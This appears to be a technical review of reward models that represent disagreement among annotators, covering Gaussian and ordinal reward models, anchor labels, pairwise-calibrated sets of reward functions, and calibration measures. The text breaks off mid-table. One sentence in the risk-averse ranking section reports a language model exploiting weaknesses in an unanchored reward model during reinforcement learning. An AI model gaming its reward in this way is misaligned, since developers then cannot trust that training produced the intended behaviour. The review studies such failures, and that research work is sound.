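*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) reviews several statistical models that don't assume one person's judgments are independent, and describes them as more realistic but hard to compute. They are easiest to apply when each person judges many of the same pairs. In one of the paper's examples, researchers asked 303 students in Vienna to choose between every pair of six universities. Datasets for training chatbots rarely have this much overlap in the pairs people judge.

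### Shifts and scales

Fang and colleagues identify another ambiguity in the mean-and-variance version. The utilities have an arbitrary level, as Bradley-Terry scores do, but they also have an arbitrary scale, because multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number doesn't change any of the predicted votes.

This doesn't matter for many purposes. If every mean becomes $c\mu + b$ and every standard deviation becomes $c\sigma$, every quantile $q$ becomes $cq + b$, so the risk-averse ranking stays the same. Explained variance doesn't change either, because $c^2$ multiplies both the numerator and the denominator.

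The problem is worse when the shift and scale differ between prompts. Annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt, so the votes are compatible with a different $b$ and $c$ for every prompt. Cattelan illustrates the general point with two studies of people's preferences between drinks, which a researcher can combine only if at least one drink appears in both.

Shifting all the scores for one prompt, or multiplying them by a positive number, doesn't change which response scores highest. A shift also has no effect in the last stage of RLHF, because the best solution depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. But doubling all the scores for one prompt has the same effect as halving $\beta$ for that prompt, so training pushes the model further from its starting point there than on other prompts.

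Comparisons between prompts are unreliable because the votes don't put different prompts on a common scale. This is a problem for a developer who wants to find the questions people disagree about most, or to reject any response whose low quantile falls below a fixed threshold. Explained variance calculated across prompts has the same weakness, because its numerator includes differences in level between prompts. The drop from 0.89 to 0.53 in the jailbreak experiment might partly reflect such differences. Using one network for all prompts probably keeps the scales roughly similar, but the votes don't guarantee it.

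Two responses to a prompt also provide too little data to determine their utility distributions. They give one vote share, but the model has to estimate two means and two standard deviations. Fixing the shift and scale still leaves two unknowns. A prompt needs at least four responses, with votes on all six pairs, to have as many vote shares as unknowns. With fewer, the estimated spreads depend on what the network has learned from other prompts.

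### Anchor labels

Fang and colleagues propose adding a small amount of information about each response on its own. Imagine asking people whether a response is at least acceptable, and whether it is good. Each label records whether the response's utility exceeds a fixed threshold, $\tau_1$ or $\tau_2$. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the probabilities of a yes, and $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, then the mean and standard deviation follow directly:

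$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + \sigma z_1$$

For example, suppose the threshold for "acceptable" is 0 and the threshold for "good" is 1. If 84% of people call a response acceptable and 50% call it good, its mean and standard deviation are both about 1. If 98% call it acceptable and 50% call it good, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is only about 0.49. One threshold is not enough because many combinations of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ give the same $q_1$. Two thresholds also put different prompts on a common scale, if "acceptable" and "good" mean the same thing to everyone and for every prompt.

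The training loss is the usual soft-label loss plus a term for these labels. The two labels place each response in one of three classes (below both thresholds, between them, or above both), and the added term is the negative log-probability of the correct class. In simulations where the true utilities were known, the method recovered both the means and the standard deviations, while a Gaussian model trained only on votes did not.

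The experiments on real data had no human anchor labels. The team instead scored every response with another AI system, either the existing reward model Skywork or one of two DeepSeek models acting as judges, and set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. The training data came from four datasets with split votes, but in one of them, PersonalLLM, the votes came from ten reward models.

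The table gives results for the smallest models, which have one billion parameters. The first figure in each cell is accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model picks the better of two responses. The second is accuracy on human choices from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. These choices come from a benchmark of 16,038 that Frick, Li and colleagues describe in *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*.

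| Training data | Bradley-Terry, soft labels | Gaussian | Gaussian with Skywork anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 44.7% / 55.6% | 48.1% / 56.8% | 67.0% / 56.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 72.2% / 57.3% | 68.7% / 56.3% | 74.9% / 57.4% |
| HelpSteer3 | 69.1% / 59.0% | 65.7% / 58.0% | 71.6% / 60.2% |
| PersonalLLM | 71.3% / 57.5% | 70.6% / 57.8% | 71.7% / 58.8% |

With every training dataset, the anchored model did at least as well as the other two on both tests. Its largest gain over Bradley-Terry was on MultiPref, largely because Bradley-Terry did worse than guessing there. It predicted human choices more accurately than Bradley-Terry by 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points. Larger models gave broadly similar results, but with three billion parameters and MultiPref data, both models with DeepSeek anchors predicted human choices slightly less accurately than plain Bradley-Terry.

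It is hard to know how much of the gain came from solving the identifiability problem. Skywork alone scored 93.1% on RewardBench and 66.5% on the human choices, far above the models in the table, so its labels may have helped by passing on some of a stronger reward model's accuracy. The baselines received no such labels, and the obvious control, a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same votes and anchors, is missing. But copying can't be the whole explanation, because a three-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer3 with anchors from the weaker DeepSeek judge reached 83.8% on RewardBench, compared with 81.7% for the judge alone and 79.4% for a Bradley-Terry model trained on the votes.

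Anchors from AI systems also provide little information about disagreement. In the proof, the labels vary from one judgment to the next, and this variation reveals the spread. But Skywork gives each response a single score, so the response is either above a threshold or below it. Such labels can show how highly Skywork scores a response, but not whether people disagree about it. The DeepSeek scores also contain a value judgment, because the researchers combined six ratings into a weighted average, with 25% for factual correctness and 10% for safety.

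Fang and colleagues also tested risk-averse ranking. They generated up to 64 responses to each of 500 prompts and used the reward model to choose one. Responses chosen by a lower quantile scored better on average under a second reward model, which served as the judge. In full reinforcement learning, the language model soon exploited weaknesses in the Gaussian model without anchors, while training with the anchored model stayed stable. These results suggest that low quantiles can protect against errors in a reward model, but they don't establish whether low quantiles serve a divided population better, because the judge gave each response only a single score.

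### Ordinal ratings and null results

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model much like the categorical one. A language model rates a response from 1 to 9, and the probabilities of the nine digits serve as the distribution, so the network needs no new parts. A response's predicted vote share is again the chance that its rating exceeds the other response's, with the two ratings drawn independently, but ties count as zero instead of half. If both responses would certainly receive a 5, each has a predicted vote share of zero. The loss therefore discourages the model from giving two responses the same rating, even when people consider them equally good.

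This method can also use labels that classify responses as bad, normal or good, which correspond to ratings of 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9. Like Fang and colleagues' anchors, these labels tie the ratings to an absolute scale. In the largest comparison, AI systems supplied most of the labels, with some manual correction, and the effect on accuracy was mixed. For a model with 32 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 66.1% to 67.3% on problems with checkable answers but fell from 91.3% to 88.9% on RewardBench. With more detailed human labels for role-playing conversations, the overall score rose from 64.3% to 65.4%, or from 68.1% to 70.2% when the training data also included general conversations.

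Predicting a distribution improved accuracy only slightly. Replacing the ordinal loss with Bradley-Terry on the same 32-billion-parameter model lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points. The paper argues that a distribution with several peaks can capture disagreement between annotators, but it doesn't test this. To rank responses, the model also reduces each distribution to its average rating, so the final output is a single score.

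Some comparisons have found no benefit. Fang and colleagues report that Evan Frick's 2025 master's thesis found that Gaussian reward models performed about as well as Bradley-Terry models. Their own results without anchors were similar. With one billion parameters, the Gaussian model beat Bradley-Terry on RewardBench after training on one dataset but lost after training on each of the other three, though it did better with eight billion parameters. Siththaranjan and colleagues' models also predicted helpfulness no more accurately than an ordinary model.

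Accuracy is a limited test of these methods because it depends only on which response the model ranks higher. It can be the same whether the model estimates the spreads well or badly. To check the spreads, researchers would need several people to rate each response on a common scale, so that they could compare the predicted variation with the real variation. So far, studies have compared predicted spreads with true ones only in simulations.

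## Sets of reward functions that reproduce the votes

Models that learn a separate range of utilities for each response can pair one student's value for G with another student's value for N. A set of whole reward functions avoids this error because each function scores N, M and G from a single point of view.

In their 2025 paper on pairwise calibration, Halpern and colleagues train sets of reward functions from vote shares alone, with no information about who cast which vote.

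### Pairwise calibration

Let $r_1, \dots, r_k$ be reward functions with weights $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_k$ that add up to one. For a given prompt, the set's predicted vote share for $y_1$ against $y_2$ is the total weight of the functions that score $y_1$ higher:

$$\hat p = \sum_{j\,:\,r_j(y_1) > r_j(y_2)} \alpha_j$$

If $p^*$ is the true vote share in the population, the set is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated when

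$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p - p^*)^2\big] \le \varepsilon$$

The average is over prompts and pairs of responses from the starting language model. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 means a typical error of about 10 percentage points.

In the grant example, two reward functions together reproduce every vote exactly. One has weight 0.8 and ranks N over M over G, and the other has weight 0.2 and the reverse ranking. A set can also reproduce the majority cycle between R, S and T. Three equally weighted functions, one for each annotator's ranking, predict the correct two-thirds share on each pair, whereas a Bradley-Terry model predicts three ties.

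Pairwise calibration depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't recover how much the grant matters to low-income students. Halpern and colleagues chose this definition partly because it is easier to analyse. They also point out that when $\beta$ is small, the final stage of training makes a language model nearly always choose the higher-scoring of two responses, however small the difference in scores.

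### What the theorems guarantee

Suppose a developer knows every vote share exactly for one prompt with $m$ responses. If each person has a consistent ranking, there is a perfectly calibrated set of at most $m(m-1)/2 + 1$ reward functions, which is 46 for ten responses. But finding such a set is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it in general unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

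Perfect sets are hard to find because some tables of vote shares can't come from any population of consistent people. If R beat S, S beat T and T beat R, each by 80% to 20%, the three winning shares would add up to 240%. They can't add up to more than 200%, because a single ranking can agree with at most two of the three results. Halpern and colleagues prove that an efficient way to find perfect sets would also detect these impossible tables, and would therefore solve the classic hard problem of arranging the points of a network in a line so that as few arrows as possible point backwards.

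Approximate calibration needs surprisingly few functions. For any $\varepsilon$, some set of

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{1}{4\varepsilon} \right\rceil$$

functions is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated. To prove this, imagine drawing $k$ annotators at random and giving each one's reward function a weight of $1/k$. On any pair, the expected squared error is $p^*(1-p^*)/k$, as in an opinion poll of $k$ people, and this is never more than $1/(4k)$. If random sets have an average error of at most $1/(4k)$, at least one set must do that well.

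The result guarantees a typical error of at most 18 percentage points with eight functions, 10 points with 25, and 5 points with 100, however many prompts, responses or annotators there are. Well-chosen functions can have a much smaller error, as the grant example shows. However, the proof uses annotators' complete reward functions, which no developer has, so it doesn't show how to find the set.

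A calibrated set might still include functions that most people would find objectionable. Halpern and colleagues define a function's disagreement score $\Phi$ as the chance that it orders a random pair differently from a random annotator. Let $\Phi_{\min}$ be the lowest score that any function can achieve. For a chosen $\beta \ge 2$, a function is an outlier if

$$\Phi > \beta\,\Phi_{\min} + (\beta+1)\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

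In an $\varepsilon$-calibrated set, the outliers' total weight is at most $1/(\beta-1)$. A developer can remove all of them and still have an error of at most $\big(\sqrt{\varepsilon} + \tfrac{1}{\beta-1}\big)^2$.

The disagreement score measures how unusual a view is, which is a poor guide to whether it is harmful. In the grant example, removing outliers as a safety measure could exclude the low-income students. Their function has a disagreement score of 0.8, while the high-income students' function has the lowest possible score, 0.2. With $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\beta = 3$, the threshold is 0.6, so the low-income function is an outlier. Removing it raises the error from 0 to 0.04, well below the theorem's limit of 0.25, and leaves only a function that ranks the grant explanation last.

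The last theorem shows that, with enough comparisons, a set's error on the training data is close to its error on new data from the same distribution, apart from a constant that comes from having only a few annotators per pair. That constant is the same for every set, so it doesn't affect which one fits best. The amount of data needed depends on how many functions the set has and how flexible they are. Even if a developer trained only the final layer of Llama-3-8B, which takes 4,096 inputs, the bound for eight functions would need nearly 40 million comparisons to guarantee anything. The largest dataset in the paper has about 263,000. Such bounds are usually very loose, so the method may work with far less data, but only experiments can show whether it does. The theorem also doesn't cover a new population, for which the weights might have to change.

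### Training one function at a time

Searching for all the functions and weights together would be too expensive, so Halpern and colleagues build the set in stages:

1. Train a reward model on soft labels, minimizing the squared difference between the vote share $p$ and $\sigma(r(y_1)-r(y_2))$.
2. For every pair, calculate the residual $e = p - \hat p$, which is the part of the vote share that the current set gets wrong.
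3. Train a new reward model on the residuals, minimizing $\big(e - \sigma(r(y_1)-r(y_2))\big)^2$.
4. Add it to the set, choose new weights for all the functions, and return to step 2.

Training stops after a fixed number of functions, or when the error on separate validation data no longer falls.

In the grant example, the first model ranks N over M over G. On its own, it predicts a 100% vote for the majority's choice on each pair, so every residual is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. The logistic function can't be negative, so the closest it can get to −0.2 is zero. The second model therefore learns to reverse every pair, and weighting the two models 0.8 and 0.2 brings the error to zero.

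This works because the majority's choice comes first in each pair. If the data listed M before N, the residual would be +0.2, and the loss would be lowest where $\sigma = 0.2$. The second model would then prefer N as well. A developer can avoid the problem by always listing the majority's choice first, or by including every pair in both orders, which moves the best value of $\sigma$ to $\tfrac12 + e$.

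### Experiments on four datasets

Halpern and colleagues trained sets of up to eight models based on Llama-3-8B. People supplied the votes in every dataset except PersonalLLM.

| Dataset | Training / test prompts | Average votes per pair | Average majority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 4,791 / 532 | 4.0 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 9,402 / 1,000 | 10 | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,000 / 1,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
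| Reddit TL;DR (summaries of posts) | 729 / 845 | 7.6 | 84% |

The baseline was an ideal single reward function that always ranks the majority's choice higher. On test prompts, sets of two to four functions had a lower squared error than this baseline on all four datasets. The improvement levelled off at about six functions.

The team also checked whether the functions in a set differed from one another. For each of 50 prompts, they generated 100 responses and had every reward model rank them. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Tau for pairs of models ranged from −0.33 to 0.69 for MultiPref, from −0.06 to 0.43 for HelpSteer2, from 0.15 to 0.35 for PersonalLLM and from 0.22 to 0.50 for Reddit.

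Low correlations could mean that the functions capture different points of view or that they are noisy. A language model's responses to the same prompt are often similar, so small errors can change their ranking. Training several models on identical labels from different random starts would show how much of the variation is noise.

The published examples are also ambiguous. When the prompt asked whether the Bible is based on facts, the first five models' top choices were all cautious and differed mainly in length and emphasis. On which sport is hardest, one model's top choice included chess, while two other models picked the same response. Halpern and colleagues say they selected the prompts to illustrate the differences.

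### Comparison with a model that predicts probabilities

The baseline predicts 100% for the majority's choice whether the real share is 51% or 99%, so it is bound to do badly when people disagree. A Bradley-Terry model also gives each response only one score, but it predicts probabilities. The table compares squared errors on the grant example and on the cycle between R, S and T.

| Prediction | Grant example | Majority cycle |
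|---|---|---|
| Best single ranking, treated as unanimous | 0.040 | 0.222 |
| 50% on every pair | 0.090 | 0.028 |
| Bradley-Terry probabilities | 0.006 | 0.028 |
| Set of reward functions | 0 | 0 |

In the grant example, Bradley-Terry removes about 86% of the baseline's error without any additional reward functions. Only the last 0.006 requires a set.

On real data, the baseline can do worse than always predicting 50%, which requires no model. If the majority share on a pair is $m$, the baseline's squared error is $(1-m)^2$ and the constant prediction's is $(m-\tfrac12)^2$. The baseline's error is therefore larger by $\tfrac34 - m$, so the constant prediction has the lower average error on any dataset where the average majority share is below 75%. If the test pairs resemble the full datasets, the constant prediction's average error is lower by 0.12 on MultiPref and 0.01 on HelpSteer2, and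 higher by 0.01 on PersonalLLM and 0.09 on Reddit. The baseline has these errors even though it uses the response each test panel preferred, which no trained model could know.

Halpern and colleagues treat a single reward function as predicting unanimous votes because a language model trained hard on one will nearly always give the response that scores highest. That is a fair description of the model's behavior but a poor one of how well a single score can predict votes. They could easily have tested a single score's predictions, because step 1 of their procedure trains a model to output vote shares, although the set then uses only that model's ranking.

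Most of these datasets also give a set of reward functions little opportunity to fit the votes better than a single one. If annotators compare only two responses to a prompt, one score gap can match the vote share exactly. With three or more responses to the same prompt, there may be no Bradley-Terry scores that match all the vote shares at once, as in the grant example. HelpSteer2 has two responses per prompt, and MultiPref and Reddit average about two pairs per prompt. PersonalLLM has about 25 pairs per prompt, so it would be the best dataset for testing whether a set has an advantage, but its votes don't come from people.

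Later work hasn't settled the question. *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models* (Shapira, Xiong and Singh) also compares the method only with a deterministic reward model. Fang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models with soft labels on three of the same datasets, but tested them on benchmarks with one correct choice per pair and didn't include a pairwise-calibrated set.

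The closest thing to a direct test uses ratings instead of votes. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) compares predicted distributions with repeated human ratings from HelpSteer2, using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to move to become the other. The distance was 0.80 for a model that outputs a distribution and 1.03 for one that outputs a single value. This is good evidence that a model can learn which responses people disagree about. But the comparison treats each response separately, so it doesn't test whether a set of reward functions captures how ratings of different responses are related.

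### Many mixtures give the same votes

A perfect match to the votes doesn't reveal the real groups, as the first section showed with one alternative to the grant population. Another alternative has these rankings:

| Ranking | Share |
|---|---|
| N over M over G | 60% |
| N over G over M | 10% |
| M over N over G | 10% |
| M over G over N | 10% |
| G over N over M | 10% |

N beats M, M beats G and N beats G, each by 80 to 20, as in the grant example. But nobody in this population ranks G over M over N, as the low-income students do in that example. The 20% who vote against the majority are a different mix of people on each pair, and only 10% of the population puts G first.

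Three responses can be ranked in six ways, and the share of each ranking is unknown. The votes give three equations and the requirement that the shares add up to one gives a fourth, which leaves two degrees of freedom. Halpern and colleagues therefore aim only to find some set that matches the votes. Such a set is enough to predict more votes on pairs, but not to decide how often a system should explain the grant (G). A system that drew a function at random and gave its first choice would produce G 20% of the time with the two-function set and 10% with the five-function set.

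It is just as uncertain which preferences on different prompts belong to the same people. Suppose 20% of people want the grant explained and 20% want jokes in their answers. Two functions can match both votes only if we assume that the same people want both. If the two preferences were unrelated, an accurate set would need four functions, one for each combination. A small set that covers thousands of prompts has to combine many unrelated preferences in each function, so a student who chose the function that explains grants might also get jokes.

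The functions may not represent lasting views, since a split vote can also come from people who waver or have no preference. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that no test using only anonymous votes on a pair can tell these cases apart. If people with no preference vote by coin toss, then when 80% of votes favor one option, up to 40% of all votes could be coin tosses.

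Saravanan and colleagues combine repeated judgments, which reveal the lasting part of the disagreement, with an option to abstain, which shows how many people have no preference. They confirmed this in simulations that satisfied their assumptions. One assumption is that a person's second answer doesn't depend on remembering the first. If it did, wavering people would look more decided than they are.

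Even this data would not distinguish the two grant populations, because everyone in both is perfectly consistent. To tell them apart, a developer would have to ask the same person about different pairs. Among students who choose M over N, everyone in the original population also chooses G over M, and nobody in the five-group population does.

Strong assumptions can sometimes replace the missing data. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that a mixture of exactly two groups, each following its own Bradley-Terry model, is identifiable except in rare special cases. This seems to require votes on at least five responses to the same prompt, since four responses give only six vote shares for seven unknowns. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) has a similar result for the Plackett-Luce model,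 which extends Bradley-Terry to full rankings. For example, two groups are identifiable if people rank their top three out of four or more responses. Both results apply only if the developer knows how many groups there are.

### Methods that use annotators' identities

If a developer knows which group each annotator belongs to, the simplest approach is to train a reward model for each group. In the grant example, this would separate the two rankings immediately. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) describes a version in which all groups share one network. The reward depends on the annotator's value group $S$, and each group has its own temperature $u$:

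$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid S) = \sigma\left(\frac{r(y_1,S) - r(y_2,S)}{u(S)}\right)$$

A group whose members choose less predictably can have a higher temperature. But as with Gaussian reward models, the votes don't determine the scale of the rewards, so a developer still can't compare how strongly two groups feel.

Halpern and colleagues object that demographic groups explain only part of how people differ, and that narrow groups may have too little data. Low-rank reward modelling (LoRe), a method by Bose and colleagues that *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses, doesn't need predefined groups. It learns $K$ shared reward functions $v_1, \dots, v_K$ and a list of weights for each annotator $n$:

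$$R_n(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{nk}\,v_k(x,y)$$

LoRe fits the functions and weights jointly, assuming that each person's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model. One shared function that scored N above M above G would be enough to reproduce the grant rankings, with a positive weight for high-income students and a negative one for low-income students. These weights link one person's choices across all the prompts they judged, whereas the weights in a pairwise-calibrated set apply to the whole population.

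*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies how to extend this to people who were not in the training data. The model infers a new person's reward function from a few of their choices. This could suit a chatbot with returning users, but the model would have no earlier choices to learn from when someone asks their first question, such as how to pay for college.

Modelling several kinds of annotator seems to help more when the annotators are more varied. *PrefMoE* (2026) tested a reward model with several specialized components on simulated control tasks, keeping the total number of comparisons fixed. With 10 annotators, it did about as well as a similar model without the components, but with 100 it was clearly better. These results may not carry over to language models, where people can disagree about far more things.

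| Method | Data about annotators | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise-calibrated set | None, but several votes per pair | One of many mixtures that match the votes |
| Group-specific rewards | Each annotator's group | A reward function for each group |
| LoRe | An identifier and several comparisons per annotator | Shared functions and each annotator's weights |
| In-context adaptation | A few choices from each new person | That person's reward function |

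Many existing datasets can't support the methods that need annotator identifiers. Echenique and colleagues note that large preference datasets are often anonymous or contain too few comparisons per annotator. Too few comparisons make a person's weights unreliable because the weights depend on that person's own choices. A LoRe model with five shared reward functions estimates five weights for each annotator, and three comparisons aren't enough to determine them.

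## Measuring calibration when people disagree

The methods in the last two sections all predict how people's votes will divide. The most common way to score such predictions compares a model's confidence with the majority's choice. When people disagree, an exact prediction of the vote shares can score worse on this measure than a badly overconfident one.

### Five measures

In the grant example, students split 80 to 20 on each of the three pairs. We can compare three models that all favor the majority's choice on every pair. The first predicts the true share, 80%. The second is the Bradley-Terry fit, which predicts 72.5% on two pairs and 87.5% on the third. The last model predicts 99% on every pair.

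Accuracy against the majority is the fraction of pairs on which a model favors the majority's choice, so all three models score 100%. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the $N$ predictions into bins by confidence, such as 70–80% and 80–90%, and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin $B_b$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{|B_b|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_b) - \text{confidence}(B_b)\big|$$

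The other three measures compare the predicted probability $p_k$ of each option with its observed share $q_k$:

$$\text{TV} = \tfrac12\sum_k |p_k - q_k|, \qquad \text{Brier} = \sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2, \qquad \text{Log} = -\sum_k q_k \log p_k$$

| | Predicts 80% | Bradley-Terry | Predicts 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ECE against the majority | 0.200 | 0.225 | 0.010 |
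| Total variation (TV) | 0 | 0.075 | 0.190 |
| Brier score | 0 | 0.011 | 0.072 |
| Log score | 0.500 | 0.518 | 0.929 |

Lower is better for every measure except accuracy. Total variation is the amount of probability that would have to move to correct the prediction, so the third model is off by 19 percentage points. The Brier score adds up squared errors over both options, which makes it twice the squared error in the previous section. The log score heavily penalizes giving very little probability to an option people choose. Most of the third model's 0.929 comes from giving a 1% chance to the option a fifth of the students chose. Even a perfect prediction of an 80 to 20 split has a log score of 0.500.

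The Brier and log scores also work with only one vote per item. If $q_k$ records one randomly chosen person's vote instead of the share, predicting the true share still gives the best expected score. Total variation, when computed against single votes, instead favors predicting 100% for the majority's choice.

### Why majority accuracy is the wrong target

The 99% model has by far the best ECE because ECE counts the majority's choice as correct, so a model that always picks that choice scores better the more confident it is. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the problem on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A predictor that output the share of people who chose each answer had an ECE of 0.25. RoBERTa, a language model trained for the task, had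 a better ECE of 0.14, although it picked the majority's answer only 74% of the time.

The usual remedy for poor calibration is temperature scaling, which divides a model's scores by a number $T$ before converting them into probabilities. A $T$ above 1 makes the model less confident, and a $T$ below 1 makes it more confident. In the grant example, a $T$ of about 3.3 would turn 99% into 80%. But developers normally choose $T$ to fit majority labels, which here would push $T$ toward zero and every prediction toward 100%. For RoBERTa, temperature scaling cut ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but total variation fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, and fewer items had nearly perfect predictions.

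Fitting $T$ to majority labels can also make the predicted shares worse, as Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*. In their artificial dataset of three clusters, annotators agreed on the outer two and split 70 to 30 on the middle one. Temperature scaling lowered ECE against the majority labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but ECE against labels drawn at random from the annotators rose from 6.26% to 9.64%. The fitted $T$ was 0.62, so scaling made the model more confident.

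Many real models are so overconfident that calibrating them to either majority labels or the full distribution of labels lowers their confidence. For one image classifier, Tao and colleagues found a best $T$ of 2.03 for majority labels and 3.18 for the full distribution, so standard temperature scaling lowered confidence too little to match the distribution. On four datasets, two with simulated annotations, their best method fitted to label distributions had 55% to 87% less error against drawn labels than standard temperature scaling.

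Even after the labels are changed, ECE can hide errors on individual items because it averages over all the items in a bin. Suppose the majority shares on two pairs are 60% and 100%, and a model predicts 80% for both. Its ECE against drawn labels is zero, but it is off by 20 percentage points on each pair and doesn't distinguish the contested pair from the unanimous one. Baan and colleagues therefore recommend measuring total variation on each item.

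### The noise floor

Scoring each item separately requires knowing its true vote share, and most datasets have only a few votes per item. If the true shares are $q_k$ and a researcher collects $n$ votes, a perfect model has an expected Brier score of

$$\frac{1-\sum_k q_k^2}{n}$$

For an 80 to 20 split and five annotators, this noise floor is 0.32/5 = 0.064, almost as high as the 99% model's score of 0.072 against the true shares. With 100 annotators, it is 0.003. The noise adds the same expected amount to every model's score, so comparisons between models stay fair on average. With five annotators, the perfect model would score about 0.064 and the 99% model about 0.136. But a score of 0.064 on its own could come from a perfect model with five annotators or a poor model with more.

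### What training on vote shares adds

Models trained on majority labels tend to be overconfident, so a model trained on vote shares may score better just because its predictions are less confident. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the improvement comes from this lower confidence.

Their data are Instagram comments that five crowd workers each rated as not cyberbullying, mild, moderate or severe. The study used 9,553 comments that at least three of the five considered cyberbullying and for which one severity level had the most votes. All five workers chose the same level for only 4.1% of them. The researchers trained two models with the same design, data and settings. One learned from the majority label and the other from the shares of mild, moderate and severe votes. They tested both models on comment threads not used in training.

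The two models were about equally good at picking the majority's level, with scores of 0.685 and 0.696 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each level equal weight. The majority-trained model had a Brier score of 0.294 and the share-trained model had 0.155, so training on shares seemed to have nearly halved the error. The researchers then improved the majority-trained model in steps, retraining it only in the last one.

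| Step | Brier score | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Majority-trained model | 0.294 | 0.318 |
| Temperature scaling, fitted to majority labels | 0.182 | 0.263 |
| Richer map, fitted to majority labels | 0.164 | 0.237 |
| Richer map, fitted to vote shares | 0.144 | 0.233 |
| Same map, with the model retrained on vote shares | 0.137 | 0.228 |
| Estimated noise floor | 0.069 | |

The richer map uses 12 adjustable numbers to convert the model's three probabilities into three new ones. It can move probability from one severity level to another, which probably matters because dissent follows a pattern. When the majority called a comment mild, 96% of the dissenting severity votes were for moderate. A single temperature fitted to vote shares reached only 0.161.

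When both models get the same calibration map, the gap between them shrinks from 0.139 to 0.007. About 95% of the apparent benefit of training on shares was therefore available without retraining, and most of that came from correcting overconfidence using majority labels alone. The remaining 0.007 seems to be real, since the share-trained model did better with all five random seeds. On the 487 comments with a severe majority, however, the calibrated majority-trained model did slightly better.

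Three of the study's other comparisons suggest that the models learned little about individual comments. A table that gave the average split for the level the majority-trained model predicted scored 0.154, about the same as the share-trained model before calibration. A model trained on majority labels that were blurred toward neighboring levels by a fixed formula, with no information about real disagreement, scored 0.167. Qwen3.6-27B, a general-purpose language model that was never given the labels, scored 0.342 without the map and 0.149 with it.

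The models were also poor at identifying divisive comments. Using a model's uncertainty to pick them out worked 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and calibration barely helped. Five votes are a noisy measure of how divisive a comment is, so the true figure may be somewhat higher. The predictions match the overall pattern of votes fairly well, but they would still be little help to a moderator who wanted to know which comments people would disagree about.

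One label per comment is enough to fit the map. The Brier score was 0.146 whether the team used all five labels or one chosen at random. Tao and colleagues also found that one label per item was enough to fit a temperature. The map's few parameters apply to the whole dataset, so the errors in single votes largely average out. A developer who has only one vote per item can therefore calibrate to vote shares, provided that each vote came from a random annotator and was not replaced with a majority label.

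The estimated floor of 0.069 is probably too low. Bisharat and colleagues computed it by treating the observed shares as the true ones, but small samples look more unanimous than the population they come from. With five votes per comment, this lowers the estimate by a fifth, so the corrected floor is about 0.086. The study also sets aside votes for "not cyberbullying", which can leave a comment with fewer than five severity votes, and the floor for those comments would be higher still. A higher floor doesn't change the order of the steps, but the final model is closer to the best possible score than it appears.

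The team repeated the analysis on a dataset about irony and another about abuse of chatbots. The table shows how much of the gap each step closed between the majority-trained model's Brier score and the noise floor.

| | Severity | Irony | Abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling, fitted to majority labels | 50% | 63% | 27% |
| Richer map, fitted to vote shares | 67% | 63% | 22% |
| Retrained on vote shares | 70% | 67% | 32% |

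On these two datasets, the map fitted to vote shares did not improve on temperature scaling, and on the abuse dataset it did slightly worse. Retraining gave a small improvement on each. Bisharat and colleagues write that temperature scaling recovers most of the closable gap on all three datasets. On the abuse dataset it closed only 27% of the gap, although that was most of what any method achieved.

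These models are fairly small and classify single comments, so the proportions may differ for reward models that compare chatbot responses. But majority labels cause the overconfidence in both cases, because they push a reward model's scores apart in the same way. A study should therefore calibrate its baseline before crediting distributional training with better predictions, a step missing from the pairwise calibration experiments in the previous section.

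### Automated raters

The best evidence for distributional training on comparisons of chatbot responses comes from automated raters, language models that judge other models' responses. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two small models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to state the probability that one response is better than another.

They compared two ways to spend 50,000 labels. In supervised fine-tuning, the rater saw 5,000 prompts with ten labels each and learned to write out the vote share. In reinforcement learning, it saw 50,000 prompts with one label each. For a stated probability $p$ and a label $y$ of 0 or 1, it received a reward of $1-(p-y)^2$. If the true share is $p^*$, the expected reward is

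$$1 - (p-p^*)^2 - p^*(1-p^*)$$

which is highest when $p = p^*$, even though the rater never sees a vote share.

The baselines included the untrained models' probabilities, with and without temperature scaling. The test set had 1,000 prompts with ten labels each. In the table, squared error is $(p-p^*)^2$, where the share of the ten labels approximates $p^*$. ECE and agreement use the majority label instead.

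| | Gemma: squared error | ECE | Agreement | Qwen: squared error | ECE | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
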